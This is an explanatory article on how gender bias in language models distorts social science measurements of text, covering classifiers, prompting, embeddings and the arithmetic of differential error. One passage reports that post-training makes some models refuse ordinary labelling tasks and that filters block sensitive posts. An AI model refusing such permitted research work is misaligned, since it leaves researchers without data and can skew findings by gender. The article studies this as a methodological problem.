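# How gender bias in language models distorts social science measurements of text

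## How do researchers measure text with language models, and where does gender bias enter?

Computational social science is research on society that analyses large digital data sets, many of which consist of text, such as social media posts, parliamentary speeches and newspaper archives. These collections are usually too big for people to read, so researchers use language models to turn each text into a category or a number. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text and can then also represent, classify or generate text. Researchers use its output as data in their statistical analysis, much as they would use survey answers. Gender bias becomes a problem in this analysis if the model makes more mistakes, or different ones, with texts by or about women. A comparison of women and men then mixes the model's mistakes with any real difference between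 them.

Researchers use language models to measure text in three ways. One is prompting, which means giving a model a text to label and an instruction in plain language. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) describes a study that prompted a model to answer 1 if a post was offensive and 0 if it was not. Social scientists call this labelling "annotation", whether a person or a machine does it.

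Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on texts that people have labelled, so that it learns to label new texts the same way. In *Feminist voices, partisan networks*, Larrondo-Ureta, Peña-Fernández and colleagues (2026) used a classifier trained on political tweets from Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom to analyse 122,972 tweets by 620 members of the European Parliament. The classifier rated women's tweets as more positive in tone than men's.

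The remaining method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or passages. Words or passages used in similar ways have embeddings that are close together, and a researcher can turn that closeness into a score. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "manager". A researcher measures how close the word is to a list such as *man, he, boy* and to a list such as *woman, she, girl*, then takes the difference as the word's association with men.

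Prompting is the newest of these methods and still rare in the leading journals. Desai and colleagues reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight flagship social science journals from 2022 to September 2025 and found 27 in which researchers prompted a model to measure a social concept, none of them from 2022. These 27 papers contained 50 measurement tasks, and researchers most often used the model's labels in their main analysis. In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) searched more widely. They screened 950 abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and kept 56 articles that used a generative model as a research tool, but they did not aim for a complete count. Neither count covers fine-tuned classifiers or embeddings, which social scientists adopted earlier. The methodological literature is larger, and *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviews 93 papers on annotation alone.

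### From posts to a regression table

Bidewell, Deligianni and colleagues (2026) combined prompting and fine-tuning in *Gendered Communication Patterns of Political Elites on Truth Social*. The researchers collected all 107,393 posts from the accounts of 129 US political figures on Truth Social, the platform Donald Trump launched in 2022. They coded the gender of the account holders, 99 men and 30 women, by hand from profiles and official web pages.

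The researchers then prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, to label each post as political or not. To check its labels, two people independently labelled 100 posts. The researchers dropped the seven on which the two disagreed, and the model reached an F1 score of 0.90 on the other 93. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of posts with a property that the model finds and the share of posts it marks that really have the property. The dropped posts were probably harder to label, so 0.90 may slightly overstate the model's performance. For emotions, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on a public collection of texts with emotion labels. Its average F1 across anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise was 0.70.

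The researchers then drew 4,000 posts by women and 4,000 by men from the full corpus. They used regression to estimate how the presence of each emotion label varied with gender, holding constant the person's office, whether the post was political, and whether it contained hate speech or fear speech. The odds ratio for women compared with men was 0.59 for anger (95 percent interval 0.52 to 0.68) and 1.58 for joy (1.42 to 1.77). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30 percent of men's posts had the anger label, for example, an odds ratio of 0.59 would mean that about 20 percent of comparable posts by women had it.

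The odds ratio of 0.59 describes the classifier's labels, so it depends both on how often women and men posted in anger and on how reliably the classifier detected anger in each group's posts. The article's main text gives the emotion score only as an average, 0.70, without separate figures for women's and men's posts, so the score does not show whether the classifier contributed to the gap. It may have contributed nothing, since Bidewell and colleagues cite earlier work on Twitter that also found less anger and more joy among Republican women than among Republican men. But *Good and Pissed*, an analysis of tweets by candidates for the US House from 2016 to 2020, reports that women used more angry rhetoric. The disagreement could easily come from studying different politicians on a different platform, or from using different measurement tools, and the published odds ratios alone cannot show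 which.

### Valid measurement and added stereotypes

Researchers can't observe concepts such as anger, ideology and sexism directly, so they choose something observable to stand for them, such as a classifier's label. Measurement validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers capture the intended concept. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the simpler example of height to explain how validity can fail. A measured height is ĥ = h + ε, where h is the person's true height and ε is the error. With a decent ruler, the errors scatter around zero and cancel out over many measurements. On dating profiles, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the error depends on gender. Comparing men and women using those profiles would therefore overstate the height gap, and collecting more profiles would not help.

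Social scientists usually test a model's validity by comparing its labels with gold labels, which they treat as correct and which most often come from human annotators. Desai and colleagues found such a comparison in 39 of their 50 tasks; for eight tasks, the papers reported no validation. Some validation samples were tiny, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. A sample of that size might include 25 posts by women, of which perhaps five are angry, too few to estimate reliably how often a model misses women's anger.

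The word "bias" causes confusion because researchers use it both for a property of texts and for a model's measurement error. Suppose a study of how the press portrays women in office includes a newspaper column that calls a finance minister too emotional for the job. The model should label the column as portraying her as emotional, even if the column is unfair. Another column reports only that the minister rejected an amendment and left the chamber. If the model applies the same label when the minister is "she" but not when the minister is "he", the model has added the stereotype, and only this addition is measurement bias. A model that ignored the sexism in the first column would also measure poorly, because it would undercount the portrayals being studied.

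In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) use "bias" to mean statistical differences in the texts themselves. They counted words in Wikipedia biographies to find those used disproportionately for each gender. Words typical of women's biographies included "romantically", "emotionally" and "cooking", while those typical of men's included "presiding" and "oversee". These counts reflect only what is in Wikipedia.

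With embeddings the line between recording and adding is harder to draw. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show why with a little algebra. Suppose, generously, that the embedding e of a document splits cleanly into a part c for the concept and a part z for everything else, such as topic, style and authorship. The squared distance between two documents is then

‖e₁ − e₂‖² = ‖c₁ − c₂‖² + ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

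A large distance can come from either term, and the total alone is not enough to tell which. Two documents that match on the concept can be far apart because they are about different subjects. Li and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in real embeddings, because training on unlabelled text does not push a model to keep c and z separate.

Classifiers can have the same problem. On Truth Social, women tended to write about the border in terms of fentanyl, while men tended to write about "illegal aliens". If a classifier has learned to associate "illegal aliens" with anger, it will find more anger in men's posts, including calm ones. This error distorts comparisons between men and women even if the classifier has learned no stereotype about angry men.

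### Whose gender?

Dinan and colleagues distinguish between the genders of the person speaking, the person addressed and the person spoken about. Most social science comparisons concern the speaker or the person spoken about, and a model that does well on one can fail on the other.

Author gender is the gender of the person who wrote or spoke the text. The typical error is uneven detection, in which women and men express the same emotion in different words and the model recognises one group's wording better than the other's. Deleting names does little to hide author gender. Bidewell and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict from a post alone whether it came from a man's or a woman's account, and it reached an F1 of 0.90, or 0.88 without Trump's posts. The classifier may have partly recognised individuals, since Kari Lake's posts about Arizona, for instance, stood out in the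 women's set. Even so, the words of a post carry a great deal of information about who posted it, and an emotion classifier works from the same words. The researchers acknowledge that staff often write politicians' posts, and they treat the account's public persona as the author. This suits a study of political self-presentation but would not suit a study of how women write.

Described gender is the gender of the person the text is about. The error here is that the label changes with the pronoun even though the reported conduct stays the same, as in the amendment story. A text can raise both problems at once, as when a woman senator attacks a male rival. A study that records only one "gender" per text may then attribute to the author's gender an effect of the described person's gender.

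Sometimes the data don't record gender and a model has to infer it, most simply from names. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, explain that this is imprecise because Andrea is a man's name in Italian but a woman's in English and German, and many Chinese and Turkish first names are used for both men and women. A wrong guess doesn't change the anger label, but it puts the person in the wrong group. Inferring gender from the content of a text can also make the results circular. If the model takes posts about cooking as a sign of a woman author, the study will find that women post about cooking because the model assumed it.

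Nearly all of this research treats gender as two categories, male and female. Stańczak and Augenstein surveyed 304 papers on gender bias in language processing and found that most do this. Larrondo-Ureta and colleagues also use two categories, and explain that this reflects the available data and not their view of gender. Dinan and colleagues allow four labels (masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown), but their "neutral" label covers both non-binary people and characters such as a magic tree. The literature therefore provides very little evidence about measurement error for non-binary people.

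### Where bias enters

Gender bias first enters during pretraining, when a model learns from huge quantities of text. Stańczak and Augenstein note that available texts mainly discuss and quote men, and the Wikipedia data that Dinan and colleagues assembled contain about ten million examples about men and one million about women. A model therefore has less text about women to learn from, and it also learns the writers' stereotypes. The resulting bias does not always disfavour women. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) found that most of the language models it examined generated negative words more often for male politicians than for female ones.

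Bias can also enter through human labels, for any model that learns from them. *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (2023) traces label bias to badly designed labelling tasks and to a mismatch between annotators and the authors they are reading. *Divided by discipline?*, a review of research on online sexism, describes a team that relabelled existing data sets using its own codebook (the written rules for assigning labels) and concluded that a large majority of the tweets marked sexist were not. A classifier trained on the old labels would reproduce these errors and still get a good F1 score if the test labels had the same fault. Training can also exaggerate a real pattern, which *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) calls overamplification. It cites models that predicted "woman" for 63 percent of people pictured in kitchens.

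After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This post-training can make a model refuse a labelling task, and some services also block sensitive text with a content filter. Desai and colleagues found one study that discarded the posts its filter had blocked and another that repeated the request until the model produced a number. It is unclear whether such choices affect a study's results. In one paper they reviewed, removing refusals left the overall results unchanged, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. Filtering could introduce gender bias if men and women write about different subjects. For example, if women write more often about sexual harassment and a filter blocks those posts, the study loses more of the women's posts than the men's, probably including some of the angriest.

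The last entry point is the researcher's wording, which is also the one the researcher controls most. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers gave the concept as a single word or short phrase with no definition. The meaning of a word like "emotional" or "assertive" then depends on patterns in the model's training text, where usage differs by gender. Adding a definition doesn't always help, because detailed definitions sometimes lower a model's accuracy. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that seemingly minor differences in prompts and settings can affect the labels.

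A prompt can even lead a model to produce data that the text does not support. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh asked GPT-5 for one to ten pieces of evidence that a seventh-century letter on government advocates a two-chamber legislature. The letter contains no such evidence, yet the model supplied an average of 7.36 pieces over 50 runs. When the prompt also allowed the answer that there was no evidence, the average fell to 0.16. The experiment did not involve gender, but a prompt that demands a rating of how emotional a speaker is, with no option to say that the text does not show it, also makes the model answer without evidence. The model can then base its rating on a stereotype.

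Embedding studies depend on word lists much as annotation depends on prompts. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the Word Embedding Association Test, a widely used embedding-based score, sometimes gives contradictory results for lists with nearly the same meaning. The effect of translation is easier to overlook. Larrondo-Ureta and colleagues put all non-English tweets through Google Translate before measuring sentiment, and they caution that this may alter gendered language. Earlier research cited by Dinan and colleagues found that translating a text makes the speaker seem older and more male.

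## How does an error linked to gender become a false finding?

The odds ratio of 0.59 for anger on Truth Social could reflect how women and men post, how the classifier labels their posts, or both. Simple arithmetic shows how much a classifier alone could contribute.

The posts that a classifier labels angry include angry posts that it has caught and calm posts that it has labelled wrongly. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of angry posts that get the label, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of calm posts that get it. If r is the share of posts that are truly angry, then

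measured rate = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, apply this formula to diagnostic codes. Suppose a code appears in the records of 70 percent of patients who have a disease and 10 percent of those who don't. If 10 percent of patients have the disease, the code will appear in 16 percent of records. If 25 percent have it, the code will appear in exactly 25 percent, because there happen to be as many healthy patients with the code as sick patients without it. The overall rate can therefore be correct even when many labels are wrong.

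### Equal error and differential error

The formula can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r. If the classifier has the same TPR and FPR for women and men, the first term cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's rate from the other's:

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

With a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10, a true gap of 4 percentage points shrinks to 3. Error rates that are equal across groups make a real gap look smaller, but they can't create a gap, and they can't reverse one unless the classifier is worse than guessing. They can also leave ratios unchanged. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* (De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratio of two disease rates stays correct if there are no false positives, however many cases go undetected. Similarly, a classifier that caught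 half of the angry posts in each group and never mislabelled a calm one would turn rates of 20 and 10 percent into 10 and 5 percent, which halves the difference but keeps one rate at twice the other.

Differential error is labelling error whose rate differs between the groups being compared. Suppose that 20 percent of posts by each gender are angry, and that the classifier has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 for men's posts, but 0.70 and 0.05 for women's. The measured rates are then

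men: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.25

women: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.18

The study would report a gap of 7 percentage points where none exists.

| Per 100 posts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Truly angry | 20 | 20 |
| Angry and labelled angry | 17 | 14 |
| Angry but missed | 3 | 6 |
| Calm but labelled angry | 8 | 4 |
| Total labelled angry | 25 | 18 |
| Labelled correctly | 89 | 90 |

The usual performance scores don't reveal this. Accuracy, the share of posts labelled correctly, is 89 percent for men and 90 percent for women, and the F1 scores are 0.76 and 0.74. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a missed angry post lowers the measured rate, while a calm post labelled angry (a false positive) raises it. In the men's posts, eight false positives outweigh three misses and add 5 points to the measured rate. In the women's posts, six misses outweigh four false positives and subtract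 2 points. High accuracy does limit the false gap, which can't be larger than the sum of the two groups' error rates. That limit is 21 points here, and it would be 2 points for a classifier that was 99 percent accurate for both groups.

The false gap, as an odds ratio for women compared with men, is 0.66, not far from the 0.59 that Bidewell and colleagues found. The error rates in this example are invented, and there is no evidence that the Truth Social classifier had similar ones, though its average F1 of 0.70 doesn't rule them out.

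False positives account for 4 of the 7 points in the false gap and missed anger for the other 3, even though the TPRs differ by 15 points and the FPRs by only 5. This is because there are four calm posts for every angry one, so the FPR applies to four times as many posts as the TPR. For a rarer emotion, false positives would account for a larger share of the gap.

The same error rates can reverse a real difference. If 18 percent of men's posts and 20 percent of women's are angry, the measured rate for men is 0.18 × 0.85 + 0.82 × 0.10 = 0.235, while the rate for women is still 0.18. The true rate is 2 percentage points higher for women, but the measured rate is 5.5 points higher for men. The errors can also hide a difference. If only 10.7 percent of men's posts were angry, both measured rates would be 18 percent, although the true rate for women would be nearly twice the rate for men.

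Researchers usually estimate such gaps with regression, which has the same problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which is about using language models in place of human participants, contains a short derivation. Let Z be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let ε be the model's error in measuring the outcome. In a large sample,

estimated slope = true slope + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

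Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the model scores one too high by δ/2 and the other too low by δ/2. The errors average zero over the whole sample. But if gender is coded as 0 or 1, the covariance between the error and gender is δ/4 and the variance of gender is 1/4, so the slope on gender is wrong by δ, the full difference between the two groups' errors.

Control variables help only if they capture the source of the error. If a classifier associates "illegal aliens" with anger, controlling for topic would remove some of that error, but it would not remove errors that arise when women and men word the same complaint differently.

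Goldstein and colleagues consider differential error a more defensible default assumption than equal error, because validation samples are usually too small to rule out differential error. Differential error can also arise without a stereotype. They point out that cutting a continuous quantity into categories can be enough to produce it. For example, a classifier will probably miss mild anger more often than fury. If women's angry posts are more often mild than men's, the classifier will miss a larger share of them, even if it treats identical wording identically.

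The size and direction of the bias can also change with the model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that models that disagree have different patterns of error, so choosing a model also means choosing its errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that errors related to a study's variables can bias a result in any direction and even reverse its sign. Two teams could therefore label the same posts with different models and publish opposite findings about gender.

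### When the label is the explanatory variable

In the examples so far, the label is the outcome, and the researcher asks whether it varies with gender. In other studies the label is the explanatory variable, for example when a researcher asks whether angry posts attract more replies. When the model labels some calm posts angry and some angry posts calm, the two groups become more alike and the measured difference in replies shrinks. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* describes this loss, known as attenuation bias, for random error in an explanatory variable.

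In the anger example, 17 of the 25 men's posts labelled angry really are angry (68 percent), as are 3 of the 75 labelled calm (4 percent). If an angry post truly gets 10 more replies than a calm one, and the errors are otherwise unrelated to replies, the study will find only 64 percent of that effect (68 minus 4), or 6.4 replies. The same calculation for women's posts gives 7.0 replies. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that anger increases replies slightly more for women, although the true effect is the same.

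The loss also depends on how common anger is. If only 2 percent of men's posts were angry, the classifier would still be 90 percent accurate, but just 15 percent of the posts it labelled angry would be angry. The estimated effect would drop from 10 replies to 1.4. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns more generally that labelling errors can bias an analysis even when accuracy is above 90 percent. De Smedt and colleagues found the same dependence in vaccine studies, where wrongly recording people as vaccinated distorts results most when few people have had the vaccine, and missed vaccinations matter more when nearly everyone has had it.

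Differential error can also produce an effect where there is none. Suppose anger makes no difference to replies, but men's posts get 30 replies on average and women's get 20. The classifier labels more of the men's posts angry, so if women and men post equally often, men wrote 58 percent of the posts labelled angry and 48 percent of the rest. The posts labelled angry then average about one more reply than the rest, only because more of them are by men. Adding gender to the regression removes this false effect, since the label is unrelated to replies within each gender. This fix is unavailable when the label is the outcome and the study is about gender, because gender is already in the regression.

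### Why a larger corpus makes it worse

Standard errors and p-values normally reflect only sampling uncertainty and are calculated as if the labels were correct. In the first anger example, with 100 posts by each gender, a typical 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about −4 to 18 points, which includes the true gap of zero. With 4,000 posts by each gender, as in the Truth Social study, the interval would run from 5.2 to 8.8 points, and with 50,000 it would run from 6.5 to 7.5. More data make the estimate more precise but bring it closer to 7 points, although the true gap is zero.

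Other systematic errors behave the same way, as a simulation in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* shows for a variable left out of the analysis. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* calls the result "precision without validity". Research with language models is particularly at risk because its corpora are usually so large. Someone who hand-coded 200 posts with the same errors would probably not have found a significant gap.

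### The Rohingya interviews

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) looked for such errors in a study of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which parents talked about their hopes for their eldest child. The interviews were in Bengali or Rohingya, and the researchers worked with machine translations of the transcripts into English. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the transcripts, marking whether each question and answer contained themes such as religious aspirations, marriage or low educational ambitions. The researchers compared language models with the sociologists on 19 of these codes.

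The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, a base model and one fine-tuned for chat. In each prompt, they defined a single code, gave four worked examples and asked the model to interpret the passage before labelling it. They compared these models with iQual, a method they had developed with others, which trains a small separate classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels.

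They then used regression to test whether the interviewees' characteristics predicted each model's errors. The characteristics included refugee status, age, sex, education, income, assets and experience of trauma, along with the age and sex of the eldest child. The last three columns of the table give the number of codes, out of 19, on which the link was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about one such code in each column.

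| Model | Average F1 | Accuracy | All characteristics together | Interviewee's sex | Eldest child's sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 91% | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 2 (base) | 0.29 | 85% | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 2 (chat) | 0.27 | 85% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| iQual | 0.54 | 97% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Accuracy is much higher than F1 because most codes are rare, and accuracy counts every answer the model correctly leaves unmarked. ChatGPT was 91 percent accurate, but its errors were still related to who was speaking.

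Gender was one of several characteristics that predicted error. The interviewee's years of education predicted ChatGPT's errors on five codes, and refugee status, the interviewee's sex and the child's sex each predicted them on four. The results for sex are hard to attribute to chance for ChatGPT and the base version of Llama 2, but those for the chat version could easily be chance. The count of ten codes for ChatGPT may slightly overstate the role of personal characteristics, because the joint test also included survey round. On one of the ten, which marks parents who make extraordinary efforts for their child, survey round was the only individually significant variable.

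The models' errors were most clearly linked to the interviewee's sex on the code for parents who expressed no ambition for their child. Other characteristics being equal, the average error on this code differed between women and men by 4.4 percentage points for ChatGPT, 6.1 for the base Llama model and 1.1 for iQual, a smaller model.

Errors related to the child's sex led to a false finding. Based on ChatGPT's labels, parents were significantly more likely to express low educational ambitions for a son than for a daughter. The sociologists' labels showed no significant difference, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. When iQual extended the expert coding to more interviews, the difference became marginally significant, still in the opposite direction from ChatGPT's. Significance depends partly on sample size, so this comparison alone would not prove that ChatGPT's errors were responsible.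 But in error tests on 667 interviews, ChatGPT's average error on this code differed by 1.7 percentage points between sons and daughters, which also suggests that its errors were the cause. On the same code, the sociologists' labels showed that refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts, a finding that ChatGPT's labels missed.

### The case for a smaller model, and later evidence

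Ashwin and colleagues argue that researchers need expert labels anyway, to check whether a language model's errors are related to the people in the study. They can then train a small model on those labels, and in Ashwin and colleagues' study the small model, iQual, did better. Estimates based on iQual's labels were close to those based on the sociologists' labels and had much smaller standard errors. Adding passages reworded by ChatGPT to iQual's training data barely changed its F1 score.

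The argument is convincing for a study like this one, but it has limits. The 789 coded transcripts contain roughly 10,000 questions and answers, which is probably more expert coding than most projects can obtain. A small model learns any gender bias in the experts' labels. The comparison may also favour iQual somewhat, because the researchers held only 200 interviews out of its training. Unless they cross-validated its predictions, the 667 interviews in the error tests include some that iQual was trained on.

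In their preprint's abstract, Ashwin and colleagues called a purpose-built model "probably preferable" to a language model. They softened this to "may be preferable" in the abstract of the final version, which *Sociological Methods & Research* published online in May 2025 and in its August 2026 issue.

Some later results are more encouraging. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, cite the Rohingya study's warning about demographic bias. They had models label Boston police reports for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness, then changed the sex and race of the people described. The changes had little effect on the labels beyond what chance would produce. This is good evidence about the effect of a described person's gender in short English reports written by police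 officers, but the study did not test for errors linked to the gender of the author.

The models that Ashwin and colleagues tested in 2023 are also long out of date, although Ashwin's team expected the problem to persist as models improved. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, used much newer models to sort 1,419 young Americans' answers about dating across party lines into 15 categories. They measured agreement with their own coding using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two student assistants reached 0.65 and 0.66, while the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 0.72. They then used the labels to predict how respondents reacted to dating profiles from the other party, and the results were almost identical whether the researchers, the students or the models did the coding.

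Better models limit how large a false gender gap can be, but Hudde and Taflinger did not test for one. They used the label as the explanatory variable and did not compare the models' errors on women's and men's answers.

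## Do embeddings show the stereotypes of a corpus or those of their training data?

Some researchers want to measure the stereotypes in a corpus. A historian studying how American books portrayed women in 1910, for example, needs a tool that captures the prejudices of those books. Word embeddings can do this if the historian trains them on the books alone, because each word's position then depends only on how those books used it. Many researchers instead download embeddings pretrained on billions of words of Wikipedia, news and other text. Scores from these embeddings can mix the associations of the corpus with those of the training text, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

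### Building a gender direction

Word2vec, a widely used embedding algorithm, learns to predict each word in a corpus from the few words around it. Words with similar neighbours end up close together, even if they never appear side by side. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) explain in *The Geometry of Culture* how this produces gender associations. Each time "nurse" shares a context with words like "she" and "her", training moves it closer to them, and "engineer" moves towards "he" and "his" in the same way.

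To measure the result, they build a gender direction from pairs of words that differ mainly in gender. Embeddings often have about 300 numbers per word, but two are enough for an example. Suppose training has produced these embeddings, each scaled to length 1:

he = (0.8, 0.6) and she = (−0.6, 0.8)

man = (0.6, 0.8) and woman = (−0.8, 0.6)

The next step is to subtract the female word from the male word in each pair:

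he − she = (1.4, −0.2)

man − woman = (1.4, 0.2)

The two differences match in their first number but have opposite second numbers, which here stand for something other than gender. Averaging the differences cancels the second numbers and gives the gender direction, (1.4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1.

The researcher projects a word onto the direction by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. If "nurse" is (−0.35, 0.94), its score is −0.35 × 1 + 0.94 × 0 = −0.35. If "engineer" is (0.28, 0.96), its score is 0.28. Positive scores are masculine, negative scores are feminine, and scores near zero are neutral.

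### A century of American books

Kozlowski and colleagues first checked whether such scores match people's associations. They asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including foods, sports, occupations and first names, on a scale from very feminine to very masculine. The average ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with gender scores from three pretrained embeddings, and at 0.78 with scores from an embedding that the researchers trained on books from 2000 to 2012.

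They then trained a separate embedding on American books from each decade of the twentieth century. Each started from scratch, so usage in the 1990s could not affect the scores for the 1900s. "Nurse" was feminine throughout but became less so, and "engineer" became less masculine. "Journalist" moved from masculine to feminine, although men still held most jobs in journalism at the end of the century. The survey respondents also rated "journalist" as slightly feminine, so the score probably reflects a real association that employment figures would not show.

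The same method can compare whole categories. Kozlowski and colleagues built a class direction from pairs such as "rich" and "poor" and measured its angle to the gender direction in each decade. In the early books, femininity was associated with high class and masculinity with low class. This association lasted about fifty years, then weakened until the two directions were almost unrelated.

Nobody can survey the readers of 1900, so there is less evidence that the early scores are valid. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the gender direction accurately separated men's first names from women's in every decade. But first names are an easy case, so this result is weaker evidence that the scores are valid for a word like "engineer".

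In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) checked embeddings against US census data. They used existing embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century, and scored each occupation by how much closer it was to the average of a list of words for women than to the average of a list for men. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with a larger share of women had more feminine scores. The relationship barely changed over time. A score of −0.05, which leans towards men, corresponded to an occupation with about 12 percent women in every decade.

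The scores also reflect more than employment. Garg and colleagues compared present-day scores with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. The ratings accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the scores, and women's actual share of workers accounted for 41 percent. In a regression with both, only the ratings were statistically significant.

For adjectives, Garg and colleagues used ratings that other researchers had collected from people in 1977 and 1990, and these also correlated with the embeddings of the matching decades. The adjectives most associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990. The associations changed most sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, which Garg and colleagues connect with the women's movement.

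In these studies, a stereotyped score is the correct result. Removing the gender direction from an embedding may make sense for the developer of a hiring tool, but it would delete the data a historian is studying.

### Word pairs and algorithms

Embedding scores agree with surveys and census figures across many words, but the score of a single word can still depend heavily on which word pairs the researcher chooses. In the two-number example, "engineer" would score 0.14 using only "he" and "she", and 0.41 using only "man" and "woman". A word at (0, 1), which scores zero when both pairs are used together, would score −0.14 with the first pair and 0.14 with the second, changing from feminine to masculine without any change in the text. Kozlowski and colleagues averaged six to ten pairs per direction and found that this matched their survey better than any single pair.

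Translating an English list of word pairs into another language creates further problems. The Dutch word *zij* means both "she" and "they", and *haar* means both "her" and "hair". In Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender, and embeddings absorb it from the articles and adjectives around the noun. A feminine score for *luna*, the Spanish word for moon, could therefore come from grammar, from poems that describe the moon as soft and emotional, or from both.

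In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to separate the two by estimating a grammatical gender direction from nearly 6,000 nouns for objects and ideas in each language. Short, neutral template sentences gave a cleaner direction than Wikipedia sentences, in which the nouns also carried social associations.

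In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained a separate embedding on English-language tweets from each of 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, DC. They compared the gender scores of themed word lists with official statistics. In states where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" scored as more feminine, women earned less relative to men, and the scores accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the pay gap. None of four randomly chosen word lists accounted for more than 9 percent of the variation in any statistic.

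In a further test of the same relationship, the figure was 61 percent with the main version of word2vec and 30 percent with GloVe, another common embedding algorithm. For words about crime and the share of women in state legislatures, it was 49 percent with word2vec and 19 percent with GloVe. Friedman and colleagues had used all the states to choose the words for this test, which probably inflated all these figures. Both algorithms used the same tweets, so a researcher who tried only one could easily overstate or understate the link.

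### Word frequency

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that embeddings are less sensitive than word counts to changes in what people write about, because a word's vector moves only if writers use the word differently, and how often they use it makes little difference. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* and found that frequency alone can change a word's gender score.

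Researchers trained embeddings on English Wikipedia, where "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Common words tended to have masculine scores. To test whether the text of Wikipedia explained this, the researchers randomly shuffled the words in five copies of the corpus. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its context, so no word should have any gender association. Common words still had masculine scores, with a large effect for words that appeared more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words also had feminine scores.

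Valentini and colleagues did not build a gender direction. They subtracted a word's average similarity to a list of male words from its average similarity to a list of female words. But the two methods are nearly the same. If all the embeddings have length 1, then

word · average(male − female) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The projection is this quantity divided by the length of the averaged difference. In the example, "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.41 to the male words and 0.90 to the female words. The difference is −0.49, and dividing it by 1.4 gives the earlier projection of −0.35. The frequency problem therefore also applies to gender directions.

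The effect of word frequency is a particular concern for historical studies. If writers use "she" more often over the decades, scores for common words could drift even when women are described exactly as before. Garg and colleagues report that gender scores for occupations moved towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, an overall shift that a change in word frequency could also produce. But a given score corresponded to about the same share of women in an occupation in every decade, and a general drift would have changed that relationship. Frequency is therefore unlikely to account for most of the trend. Results for a few very common words that haven't been checked against outside data such as the census deserve more suspicion.

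Valentini and colleagues recommend a simpler measure that counts how often a word x appears near words for women and near words for men:

score = log [P(x near female words) / P(x near male words)]

If "nurse" makes up 30 of every million words near female words and 10 of every million near male words, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Each count is relative to its own group, so a surplus of "he" does not by itself make words look masculine. On the shuffled corpora, this score showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it was slightly skewed towards men throughout. But it is noisy for rare words and misses indirect associations. If female words appear near "nurse" but never near "carer", the score will not capture any association between women and "carer". An embedding can, because "carer" and "nurse" appear in similar contexts.

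### Small corpora

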